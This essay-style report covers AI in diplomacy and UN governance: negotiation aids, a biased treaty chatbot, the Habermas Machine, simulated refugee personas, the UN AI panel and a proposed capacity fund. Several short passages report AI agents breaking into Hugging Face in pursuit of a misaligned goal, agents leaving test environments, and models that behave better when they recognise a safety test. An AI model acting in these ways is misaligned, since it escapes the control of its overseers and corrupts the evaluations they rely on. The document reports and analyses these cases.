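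Before signing a long contract for an AI tool, a health ministry could test whether clinicians' own skills have declined since they began using it. It could switch the tool off for a week in a few clinics, with doctors on hand to catch serious mistakes, and compare the clinicians' errors with those they made before they had it. If they did worse, the ministry would need to arrange regular practice without the tool, and perhaps find a second supplier, before introducing it in every clinic.

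## AI help for small delegations and public deliberation

Diplomats from small and poor countries could also use AI for work that their governments can't hire enough people to do. In August 2025, more than 160 countries met in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution. Countries from the Global South often send only two people to such talks, and those two must read documents that dozens of people handle in other delegations, according to *Negotiate more effectively with AI* by GIZ, Germany's development agency.

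The two delegates also miss most of the meetings, because several run at once. Many delegates in their position are new to the subject, since poorer governments often move officials between posts, and the documents may not be in their language. The workload is growing. Between the UN climate conferences of 2015 and 2024, the number of delegates rose from 30,372 to 54,148 and the number of official documents rose by 27%, according to the magazine UN Today.

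### What the tools can and cannot do

GIZ built a free application called NegotiateAI for the plastics talks. It sorts countries' submissions by theme, answers questions in several languages, compares positions and tracks changes between drafts. A delegate from an island state could use it to find out within minutes which countries share her view on single-use plastics.

German ministries and the development agency GIZ built NegotiateCOP for COP30, the November 2025 climate conference in Brazil. The tool searches thousands of submissions and picks out each country's demands and "red lines", according to *Small delegations, big impact* by BMZ, the German development ministry. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that the tool's designer, Johannes Jacob, said it could help smaller delegations such as those of El Salvador and Ivory Coast. The conference website offered a chatbot in more than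 50 languages that delegations could use to follow texts and find precedents, according to COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change*.

Large delegations can use all of these too. Suppose a delegation has to read 3,000 pages at 30 pages an hour. Two people sharing the work need 50 hours each, while thirty people need a little over three. If software cuts the reading by 80%, each member of the small delegation saves 40 hours and each member of the large one saves less than three. But if six meetings run at once, the small delegation can still attend only two, while the large one can cover all six and use its spare hours to draft amendments.

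UN Today reports that more and more delegations, particularly from developed countries, are giving their negotiators AI tools. A rich country can add its own files to these tools, such as embassy reports on what other governments say in private, which no free public tool contains. It could also use the tools to find the members of a rival coalition that are most willing to compromise on their red lines, and offer them a separate deal.

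### The high-seas treaty chatbot

In June 2023, UN members adopted a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, after almost two decades of negotiation. Developed and developing countries had argued over how to share the benefits from marine genetic resources, the genetic material of sea life that companies may use in products such as medicines. For *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024), Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues built a chatbot to answer questions about this treaty. Some of them had already seen delegates at the UN use ChatGPT to draft statements and whole presentations.

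They gave the bot documents from the last negotiating session, including the final text, earlier drafts, countries' proposals and statements, and news bulletins about the talks. A program cut these into passages of about a paragraph and turned each into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same with each question. It then ranked the passages by the angle θ between the question's vector q and each passage's vector p, where

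cos θ = (q · p) ÷ (|q| |p|).

A value closer to 1 means the meaning is more similar. The bot sent the question and the closest passages, up to about 2,250 words of them, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and instructed it to answer from those passages.

Ziegler and colleagues checked the bot's answers against the treaty and what they knew of the talks. It did best on specific details, such as the steps in an environmental impact assessment. But when they asked how the treaty defines "cumulative impacts", it gave two options from an abandoned draft. It also said that marine genetic resources are the "common heritage of mankind", a legal principle that affects who may profit from them. The treaty does not give them that status, so a delegate who trusted this answer might claim a right that her country doesn't have.

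The evidence that the bot leaned towards developed countries comes from a few exchanges. It answered yes when asked whether the treaty had prioritised access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits. It gave the same answer when asked to take the perspective of developing countries, and mentioned money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, as a further benefit. Ziegler and colleagues write that most negotiators from developing countries would disagree, and that many of those countries object to the fund's conditions. In another exchange, the bot defended the treaty's rules on environmental assessments after the user called them a failure, but it listed several criticisms from developing countries when the user asked for them.

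These exchanges show that a chatbot can give slanted answers, but Ziegler and colleagues did not measure how often it does. They were looking for a bias towards developed countries and chose examples to illustrate it. The two questions about environmental assessments are weak evidence of this bias, because the first invited an argument and the second asked for criticisms. A stronger test would put a few hundred questions to the chatbot and have negotiators from developed and developing countries mark the answers.

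GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. A current model could read most of the documents at once and would probably not confuse a draft with the final text. But Ziegler and colleagues still found the biases when they tried GPT-4, and even a model that made no reading errors would miss objections that nobody wrote down.

### From the documents to a country's position

Rich countries have the staff to write more statements and papers, so their views fill more of the record. Poorer countries write less, and some of what they write never appears in English. Diplomatic politeness also hides disagreement, since delegates who disagreed may report only that they had "robust exchanges".

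The bot's search can make the imbalance worse. A question about benefit-sharing closely matches the treaty's own heading on the "fair and equitable sharing of benefits", whether or not the sharing works in practice. Suppose that 5% of the relevant passages contain an objection and the bot picks 20 passages at random. The chance that it picks no objection at all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The model then writes its answer from these passages and from patterns it learned in training, mostly on text from richer countries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the bot overstated equity's place in the treaty partly because corporate websites promote equity enthusiastically.

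An official who joined the talks last week may not notice the slant. She tells her minister that the treaty already gives priority to benefit-sharing, the minister sees no reason to ask for more, and the country stays silent at the next meeting. The record of that meeting then has one fewer objection to inform the next chatbot's answers. Ziegler and colleagues did not follow any delegation through these steps, so this part of the argument is plausible but unproven. They cite a study in which clinicians who knew little about AI were seven times more likely to follow its recommendations.

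Better questions help a little. When Ziegler and colleagues asked what the Pacific island states had proposed, the bot described their call for a more ambitious system of benefit-sharing. Choosing which documents the assistant draws on should help more. According to *ClimateAction-AI*, AGNES, a support group for African climate negotiators, offers an assistant that works from the group's own library and shows its sources. Such a library could include private notes on why a proposal failed, which official records leave out for the sake of politeness. When the library has nothing on a question, the assistant gives general context without a citation, and the model's bias can return.

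### The Habermas Machine

AI can also draft compromises. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on 5,734 people in Britain.

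Participants in groups of about five each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings as in an election, using a voting rule that prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members ranked a few of the drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new drafts that took account of the criticism.

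The researchers compared the machine with people by making one person in each of 75 six-person groups the mediator and offering a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced diplomat.

Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead over the smaller on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not become less divided. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI. The AI's statements gave minorities at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of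 members on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine cannot check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on a false statement.

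Treaty talks differ from these experiments, partly because a single state can often block agreement. Suppose five delegations score two drafts out of ten. Draft A gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and draft B gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. Draft A has the higher average (7.4 against 5.8), and it would win under the machine's voting rule because four of the five prefer it. But the fifth delegation would probably block it, so only B could become a treaty. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of the system that could consider only the most dissatisfied participant. B would win under that rule, so whoever picks the rule has some power over the outcome. They also warn that the second rule may reward people who exaggerate their dislikes, as diplomats often do when negotiating.

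Some critics doubt that a system should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. A poor country may need the record to show that it lost an argument, so it can reopen the matter later. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view. That answers much of the objection, provided the people running the system ask for such statements.

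Negotiators have begun to try using AI to find common ground. In July 2025, a group from nine African countries used it at the UN climate body's campus in Bonn to set out their priorities and look for overlap, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). The evidence that it helped comes from participants' feedback. Their task was also harder than that of the British volunteers, who didn't need a minister's approval to change their positions.

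### Simulated refugees

An AI mediator can read a thousand opinions, but people still have to write them and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this effort as the main limit on such systems and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, similarly proposes AI agents that simulate the views of groups international bodies seldom hear, such as people in war zones, the very young and the very old. The aims are to assess needs quickly in a crisis, give diplomats practice in negotiating, and test policies in virtual dialogues between hostile groups.

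Albrecht's team at the UN University centre that opened the 2018 debate on AI and global governance built two such agents. Amina simulates a Sudanese refugee in a camp in Chad, and Abdalla simulates a fighter in the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's war. A program that Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent" gathers research and cultural material about each group, and a language model uses this material to answer. Amina appears as a talking avatar and told a reporter "I'm hanging in there, yeah", according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*.

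The team tested Amina on 20 survey questions that were not in its material, and 16 of its answers matched those of real refugees. If the 20 were a random sample of possible questions, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Estimating it to within five points would take about 250 questions, all of which real refugees would have to answer first. Amina also gives only one answer at a time. If 60% of a camp wants cash and 40% wants food, a persona that asks for cash matches the majority but leaves out the 40% who want food.

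The builders were researchers and students, mostly at American universities, with an adviser who had worked for Doctors Without Borders. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (2025), Albrecht's paper on the experiment, recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve a persona like Amina, and that communities be able to opt out. Opting out is hard to arrange when the persona is a composite, because no single refugee can withdraw from it. An organisation that approves the persona may also not speak for the whole camp. Researchers have suggested AI proxies for future generations too, who can't correct them.

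When the team presented the personas at a workshop, aid workers and mediators objected that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Albrecht reports this criticism in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025) and agrees that personas should add to human participation, not replace it. But consulting a persona again costs almost nothing, while a survey means paying for interpreters and vehicles, so an agency whose budget has just shrunk will be tempted to count a conversation with the persona Amina as consulting refugees.

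Abdalla is easier to defend because a mediator who practises on a simulated commander isn't excluding a real person from a discussion, although a poor simulation might teach the wrong lessons. Amina might also be useful during an epidemic, when interviews are dangerous, if staff check the answers with real people as soon as they can. In most other cases, an agency could use the same technology to translate and summarise what a thousand real refugees say. Refugees could then complain if the summary misrepresented their words, but they can't check Amina's answers this way because those answers don't summarise anything they said.

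### What a UN secretariat would have to provide

The secretariat, the staff who organise a negotiation, could do a great deal to make AI useful to small delegations, starting with better-organised documents. In the plastics talks, countries' submissions were stored in an unstructured database. A secretariat could label each text as current or superseded, which would help prevent mistakes like the one about cumulative impacts. It could also invite every country to file a short list of unresolved objections in its own language, and then translate the lists. These steps would cost far less than building a model and would improve every tool that uses the record, including those of rich delegations.

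A shared tool would spare small countries from each building their own, but it would have to keep their questions private. A delegation that keeps asking what others would offer in return for dropping a demand reveals that it may give up that demand. Ziegler and colleagues' bot sent every question to OpenAI's servers. NegotiateCOP requires no registration and does not store questions, according to BMZ, Germany's development ministry. But Germany takes part in the climate talks itself, so other delegations have to trust a fellow negotiator. A tool run by the secretariat would remove that conflict of interest. Outside auditors would still need to check it, because secretariat officials help the chair find a compromise and would like to know how far each country will go.

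NegotiateAI's code is open source, so a regional group with a few engineers could run its own copy. If the group also ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would not have to trust anyone else with its questions. Delegates should also be able to put a question to several models from different countries, since the company that trains a model shapes its answers. If an American and a Chinese model give different answers about what a clause requires, the delegate will know that she needs to check the clause herself.

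Delegates need training to notice when to do this. Yoshitaka Ota, who helped make the high-seas bot, began the project after colleagues who work with negotiators asked whether ChatGPT was safe to use, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Leveraging Technological Equity*. His team has since run a workshop on it for policymakers. The UN climate body also has a programme to help small island states and the least developed countries use AI.

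Ziegler and colleagues worry that rich countries will treat chatbots as a cheap replacement for other help. Older kinds of help produce people who can speak in a meeting. IIED's *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* (2025) reports that thirteen early-career negotiators from the least developed countries took on formal leadership roles in the climate talks in 2024. If donors paid for a chatbot by cutting travel grants, a delegation of two might shrink to one well-briefed person who can attend only one meeting at a time.

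## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from the major discussions on governing AI. Most countries also lack staff who can assess the strongest models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly tried to address both problems by creating the panel and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

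### What the Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. American and Chinese institutions made 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, but the two countries have only four of the 40 seats.

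One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel must publish a report every year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that safety tests rely on data chosen by the companies, but not that they should demand more data. It must work from existing research. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue may deal with military AI, so the panel can study how a model finds flaws in a hospital's software, but not how an army uses the same model against an enemy.

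The UN supports the panel from its existing budget, and voluntary donors pay for the rest. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy.

The Dialogue is open to every UN member, and companies, campaigners and researchers also take part. Meetings last up to two days and alternate between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report, ministers speak, and participants discuss themes. Each year the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary. During a review of the Global Digital Compact in its session that starts in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

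### The American vote against the panel

The consensus of August 2025 did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Euronews (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres expected the panel to let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technology. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

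The panel can't make rules, inspect companies or even recommend policies, so it doesn't give the UN control of AI. There are good reasons to fear such control, since many of the General Assembly's members censor their own citizens. American opposition to the panel matters mainly because American companies hold much of the unpublished information it would need, and the US government is best placed to make them share it.

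### What the panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting in person for three days and online more than 60 times. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, compares this pace with that of the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years to produce each assessment. At the climate panel's pace, an assessment begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would appear in late 2028 or 2029. But the climate panel uses the time to review its drafts extensively. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

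The preliminary report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but little evidence of how well they work. It also could not say whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. A finance minister whose consultants have promised faster growth could cite this uncertainty when asking for their evidence.

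In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The panel wrote that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. A ministry with no AI specialists could read this assessment within about two months of the break-in.

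### What a shared report leaves out

A shared report narrows the knowledge gap between governments more than the one between governments and companies. An official in Malawi can now read the same summary as an official in Britain, but neither can read the test results that OpenAI does not share.

The panel's account of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, illustrates the problem. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, traced the claims about Mythos to three documents, two from Anthropic and one from Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme. The post calls this sourcing a closed circle, and the panel's reference list supports that description. The claims may still be true, and few outsiders could have checked them because Anthropic had chosen who could use the model. But the panel could, within its mandate, have stated beside each claim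 who produced the evidence and whether anyone independent had confirmed it.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities described in the report "independently verified" in the panel's press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That overstates what the panel's forty members could do in three months by reviewing existing research.

Relying on existing research also means the panel will know least about the countries that most need its help, because, as it found, research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. The panel cites a case in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, where machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It could report this error only because somebody had already tested Tigrinya.

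### Information, access and testing

A right to information would let the panel ask every developer the same written questions. It could ask OpenAI, Google and Anthropic how often their agents had left a test environment in the past year and what happened each time. A government buying an agent for its tax office could then compare the companies, which it can't do if each chooses what to publish. The panel would still have to trust the answers. Companies could also object to sharing secrets with people who work for competitors. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The panel would need a strict rule barring those members from competitors' files.

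Access to the models would let the panel check some of the answers. An ordinary account isn't enough, because a model may recognise a safety test and behave better than usual. Researchers have tried to detect dishonesty from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. But outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if its maker gives them access to the activations.

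Access before release would be the most valuable, because OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption weaknesses with unreleased models. It would also be the hardest to get. The US government is unlikely to let experts from 37 countries examine models that can find such weaknesses, because it would reasonably fear leaks. More realistically, a trusted laboratory could run tests that the panel designs and report only the results.

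Testing ordinary chatbots in neglected languages would require no secrets. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in one medical translation in 200. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, testers need n translations, where

0.995ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives an n of about 600. A hundred languages would require 60,000 translations. Native speakers who spent two minutes on each would need 2,000 hours in total, about a year's work for one person. Clinics could then learn which languages to avoid before a patient gets the wrong drug. The Assembly would have to widen the panel's mandate first, and could do so at its review.

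The UN General Assembly can't give the panel a right to companies' information, because its resolutions don't bind companies. That right would have to come from governments with authority over the developers. For example, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission could share some of its findings with the panel, though its duty to protect trade secrets would limit this. Without such help, the panel can help more people learn what researchers have published, but not what companies withhold.

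### The panel's independence

Governments will believe the panel only if they trust its members. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel's preliminary report names its donors but doesn't give the amounts or conditions of their donations. The report also doesn't include declarations of the members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database.

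Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary line by line. The panel partly answered this in September, when it announced that its findings need no UN review or approval. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that promise doesn't cover their shares, salaries or research grants.

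*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such ties don't prove bias, and the panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, published four days earlier, was hardly flattering to the company. Still, readers who learn about a financial tie from a newspaper will wonder what else the panel has left out. Publishing every member's declaration of interests would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

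Some of the difficulty goes back to the negotiations. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution sets no procedure for settling disagreements, so the panel's officers must both write and apply the rules. The preliminary report offers a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues would rather the panel showed its disagreements. A minister choosing between regulating now and waiting would learn more from knowing that the experts had split 25 to 15, and why.

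Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this criticism comes partly from a supporter of the idea.

### Human responsibility and dependence

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which doesn't mention the people who set their goals. By contrast, the OECD in 2019 defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". If a law copied the panel's wording, a bank might find it easier to blame its software for refusing a loan.

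The criticism is fair about the definition but less so about the whole report. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, and the panel also writes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. But in September the panel again didn't say who was responsible when it announced that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked".

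In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN warns about dependence on a few companies while promoting it. A country that follows the UN's advice may build a data centre with private money, fill it with Nvidia chips and run OpenAI's models there. More of its people will use AI, but the same foreign companies will gain customers and influence. McNeil similarly criticises the UN's proposed AI fund, which may depend on those companies for donations.

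He is right that spreading the use of AI and spreading control over it are different aims. But he faults the panel for not recommending reforms, when the Assembly forbade it to recommend any. The panel also tells governments that access alone doesn't give them capacity, and that a maker can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. His argument is stronger against the UN officials who promote adoption, because they are free to attach conditions. They could, for instance, support only projects in which the country keeps its data and can change supplier. Refusing foreign AI would also avoid dependence, but clinics like those in Nairobi would lose tools that reduce their mistakes.

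### An equal say in Geneva

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations took part.

If the 118 countries that UNCTAD counted as excluded from the earlier talks are all UN members, only 75 of the UN's 193 members had taken part, so at least 88 of the 163 delegations in Geneva (163 − 75) must have come from excluded countries. Guterres said that 111 participants had never joined any such discussion, which fits UNCTAD's count if he meant countries.

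The session was new in being part of a regular series of meetings on AI that any country can join without an invitation. The United Nations advertised it as the first time that every country had a seat at the table on AI. That goes too far, since UNESCO's member states had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

A country with a seat at the two-day meeting still gets little time to speak. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take more than eight hours. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online. He was referring to the two-month conference that wrote the UN Charter in 1945.

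Tammsaar and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw growing agreement: AI's promise and its implications, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. These closely follow the topics the Assembly had set beforehand. The summary also repeats the resolution's list of "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical" implications.

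The co-chairs raise two new points. First, they single out the protection of children, whom the resolution never mentions. But rich countries were already pursuing this. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments on child safety by advanced economies at a summit involving France. Second, the co-chairs say that countries need capacity and not only access. This is better evidence that the newcomers had some influence, because it is mainly poorer countries that lack capacity, though the panel had made the same argument in its report a few days before the session.

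The four areas leave out human oversight and open models, both on the Assembly's list, and include no request for companies to disclose anything. Attendance therefore seems to have changed the emphasis of the text more than its substance.

Large companies also had another way to be heard. A separate commission convened by the UN and its telecommunication agency was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Common Dreams reported that the commission's co-chairs were Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and that Amazon's chief executive was a member. It makes sense for the UN to talk to the people who own the data centres, but an executive on a small commission had a much better chance of persuading anyone than a delegate who got three minutes in a hall of thousands.

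### The session in May 2027

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. Co-chairs choose the main topics, so Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people, will have far more influence than it would as an ordinary participant.

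The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that every country will accept. Human rights are an example. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the statements that countries made in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. The statements from Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. That doesn't necessarily mean they opposed including them. The co-chairs could list human rights as an area of agreement because they wrote the summary themselves, but in 2027 governments will have to accept the wording.

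According to EJIL: Talk!, access to technology will probably be the easiest subject to agree on. Agreement on it would also change the least, because companies already want more customers. If a draft required developers to tell every affected government about a serious incident within three days, the United States might object to the duty, and another state might object to letting outsiders investigate. The states might then settle for a nonbinding call to share best practices, which nobody opposes.

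Governments could instead put a stronger text to a vote in the Assembly, as they did with the panel's members. The United States would probably vote against it, and the text wouldn't bind American companies. It could still help countries that buy AI, because Barbados and its neighbours could copy the three-day rule into their contracts.

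## The proposed UN fund for AI capacity

Barbados can write a rule into its contracts, but it needs engineers to check whether the seller follows it. Many poorer countries can't afford them, and since 2024 the UN has been discussing a fund that could help pay for these engineers.

### Two years of proposals

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN advisory body that recommended the UN's scientific panel, also proposed a global AI fund. The fund was to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least enough computers, data and skilled people to adapt AI to its own needs. The body also wanted a network offering training, compute and datasets to researchers and social entrepreneurs, according to PATH's *What the AI report gets right*.

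Governments were more cautious. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. His response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion.

By February 2026 the target was $3 billion. Guterres said in a speech in Delhi, published by the United Nations, that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the few companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026). The fund was still a proposal in November, allAfrica reported. Guterres leaves office at the end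 of December. No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money.

This is a bad time to ask for money for the fund. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN itself risked "imminent financial collapse", and rich countries have sharply cut their aid, according to *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026).

The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* already promises a $60 billion fund, twenty times as large as the UN's, so donors may also ask why the UN needs its own. Guterres answers that several such announcements don't identify their source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. These are mostly small islands, landlocked countries and some of the world's poorest states.

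### Recipients, management and sources of money

Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had none. Tier 1 countries have some computers in universities or government offices and are trying AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries train large models. The fund would mainly give grants to tier 0 countries, where private investors expect too little return to lend. It would aim to move a group of countries up to tier 1 within two to four years, and could then close.

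Guterres wants to pay out grants as countries reach agreed milestones. It would be easy to choose bad milestones, such as writing a national strategy, because a ministry can pay a consultant to write one that nobody uses. His report praises a German course for officials because over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. No official can implement a national strategy alone, and some of these countries would probably have adopted one anyway. A better milestone would test a skill. For example, an examiner could give a ministry's staff a chatbot with twenty known faults and count how many they find.

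A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would guide the fund's decisions, and independent experts would assess proposals. The UN does not specify how many votes recipients would have. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions but report its spending only as a total, so outsiders might not learn how much went to a donor's own cloud business.

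Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions, roughly what the world spends on online shopping in a year. He cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and other governments required airlines by law to collect that charge, so it is better evidence for a small tax than for a voluntary donation.

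Another idea is to copy vaccine bonds. Donors legally commit to payments over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those promises, and the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres's report describes such bonds as particularly suitable for data centres. But while a vaccine can protect a child for decades, chips are out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying in 2040 for chips scrapped in 2032. Bonds would suit language data better, since people can keep using it.

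### What $3 billion would buy

The largest cloud companies are projected to invest about $770 billion in 2026. The fund's $3 billion target is 0.39% of that, or about what these companies would invest in 34 hours.

If the fund spent everything on renting H100 chips at $3 an hour, each chip would cost $26,280 a year. Over four years it could rent

$3,000,000,000 ÷ (4 × $26,280) ≈ 28,500 chips.

That is fewer than the about 45,000 H100s needed to match the first chips planned by Humain, the Saudi company. Divided among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, it comes to about 310 chips each. With those chips, a country could run perhaps fifteen copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, which would be useful to its ministries, but it could not train a competitor to the leading models.

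People and data are much cheaper. The budget below divides the money among three uses. The prices and quantities are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Use | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data in 1,000 languages | For each language, 10,000 questions with checked answers (one hour's work each) and 500 hours of transcribed speech (11 hours' work each). Pay is $15 an hour, and management adds half as much again. | $350 million |
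| Testing institutes in 92 countries | 20 staff each for four years, at $80,000 per person per year including office and equipment | $590 million |
| 19,000 rented H100s | $3 an hour, day and night, for four years | $2 billion |

On these assumptions, $1 billion would pay for all the data and institutes. If both cost twice as much, they would still fit within $3 billion. By contrast, doubling the number of chips would barely change the world's distribution of compute.

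Companies are unlikely to pay for this testing and data. A company that publishes a set of medical questions in Hausa helps its competitors as much as itself. If it keeps the questions private, a health ministry can't use them to check the company's chatbot. Xinhua reports that the UN panel, which ranked data highest for reuse, also found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. But Melamed and Ladd write in *People, Power, and AI* that policy on AI and growth focuses almost entirely on hardware, especially data centres.

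Twenty people could find out whether a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a malaria drug in Chichewa and tell the ministry before it signs a contract, but the seller would still decide whether to fix the fault. A team of that size could not work out whether a frontier model can break encryption.

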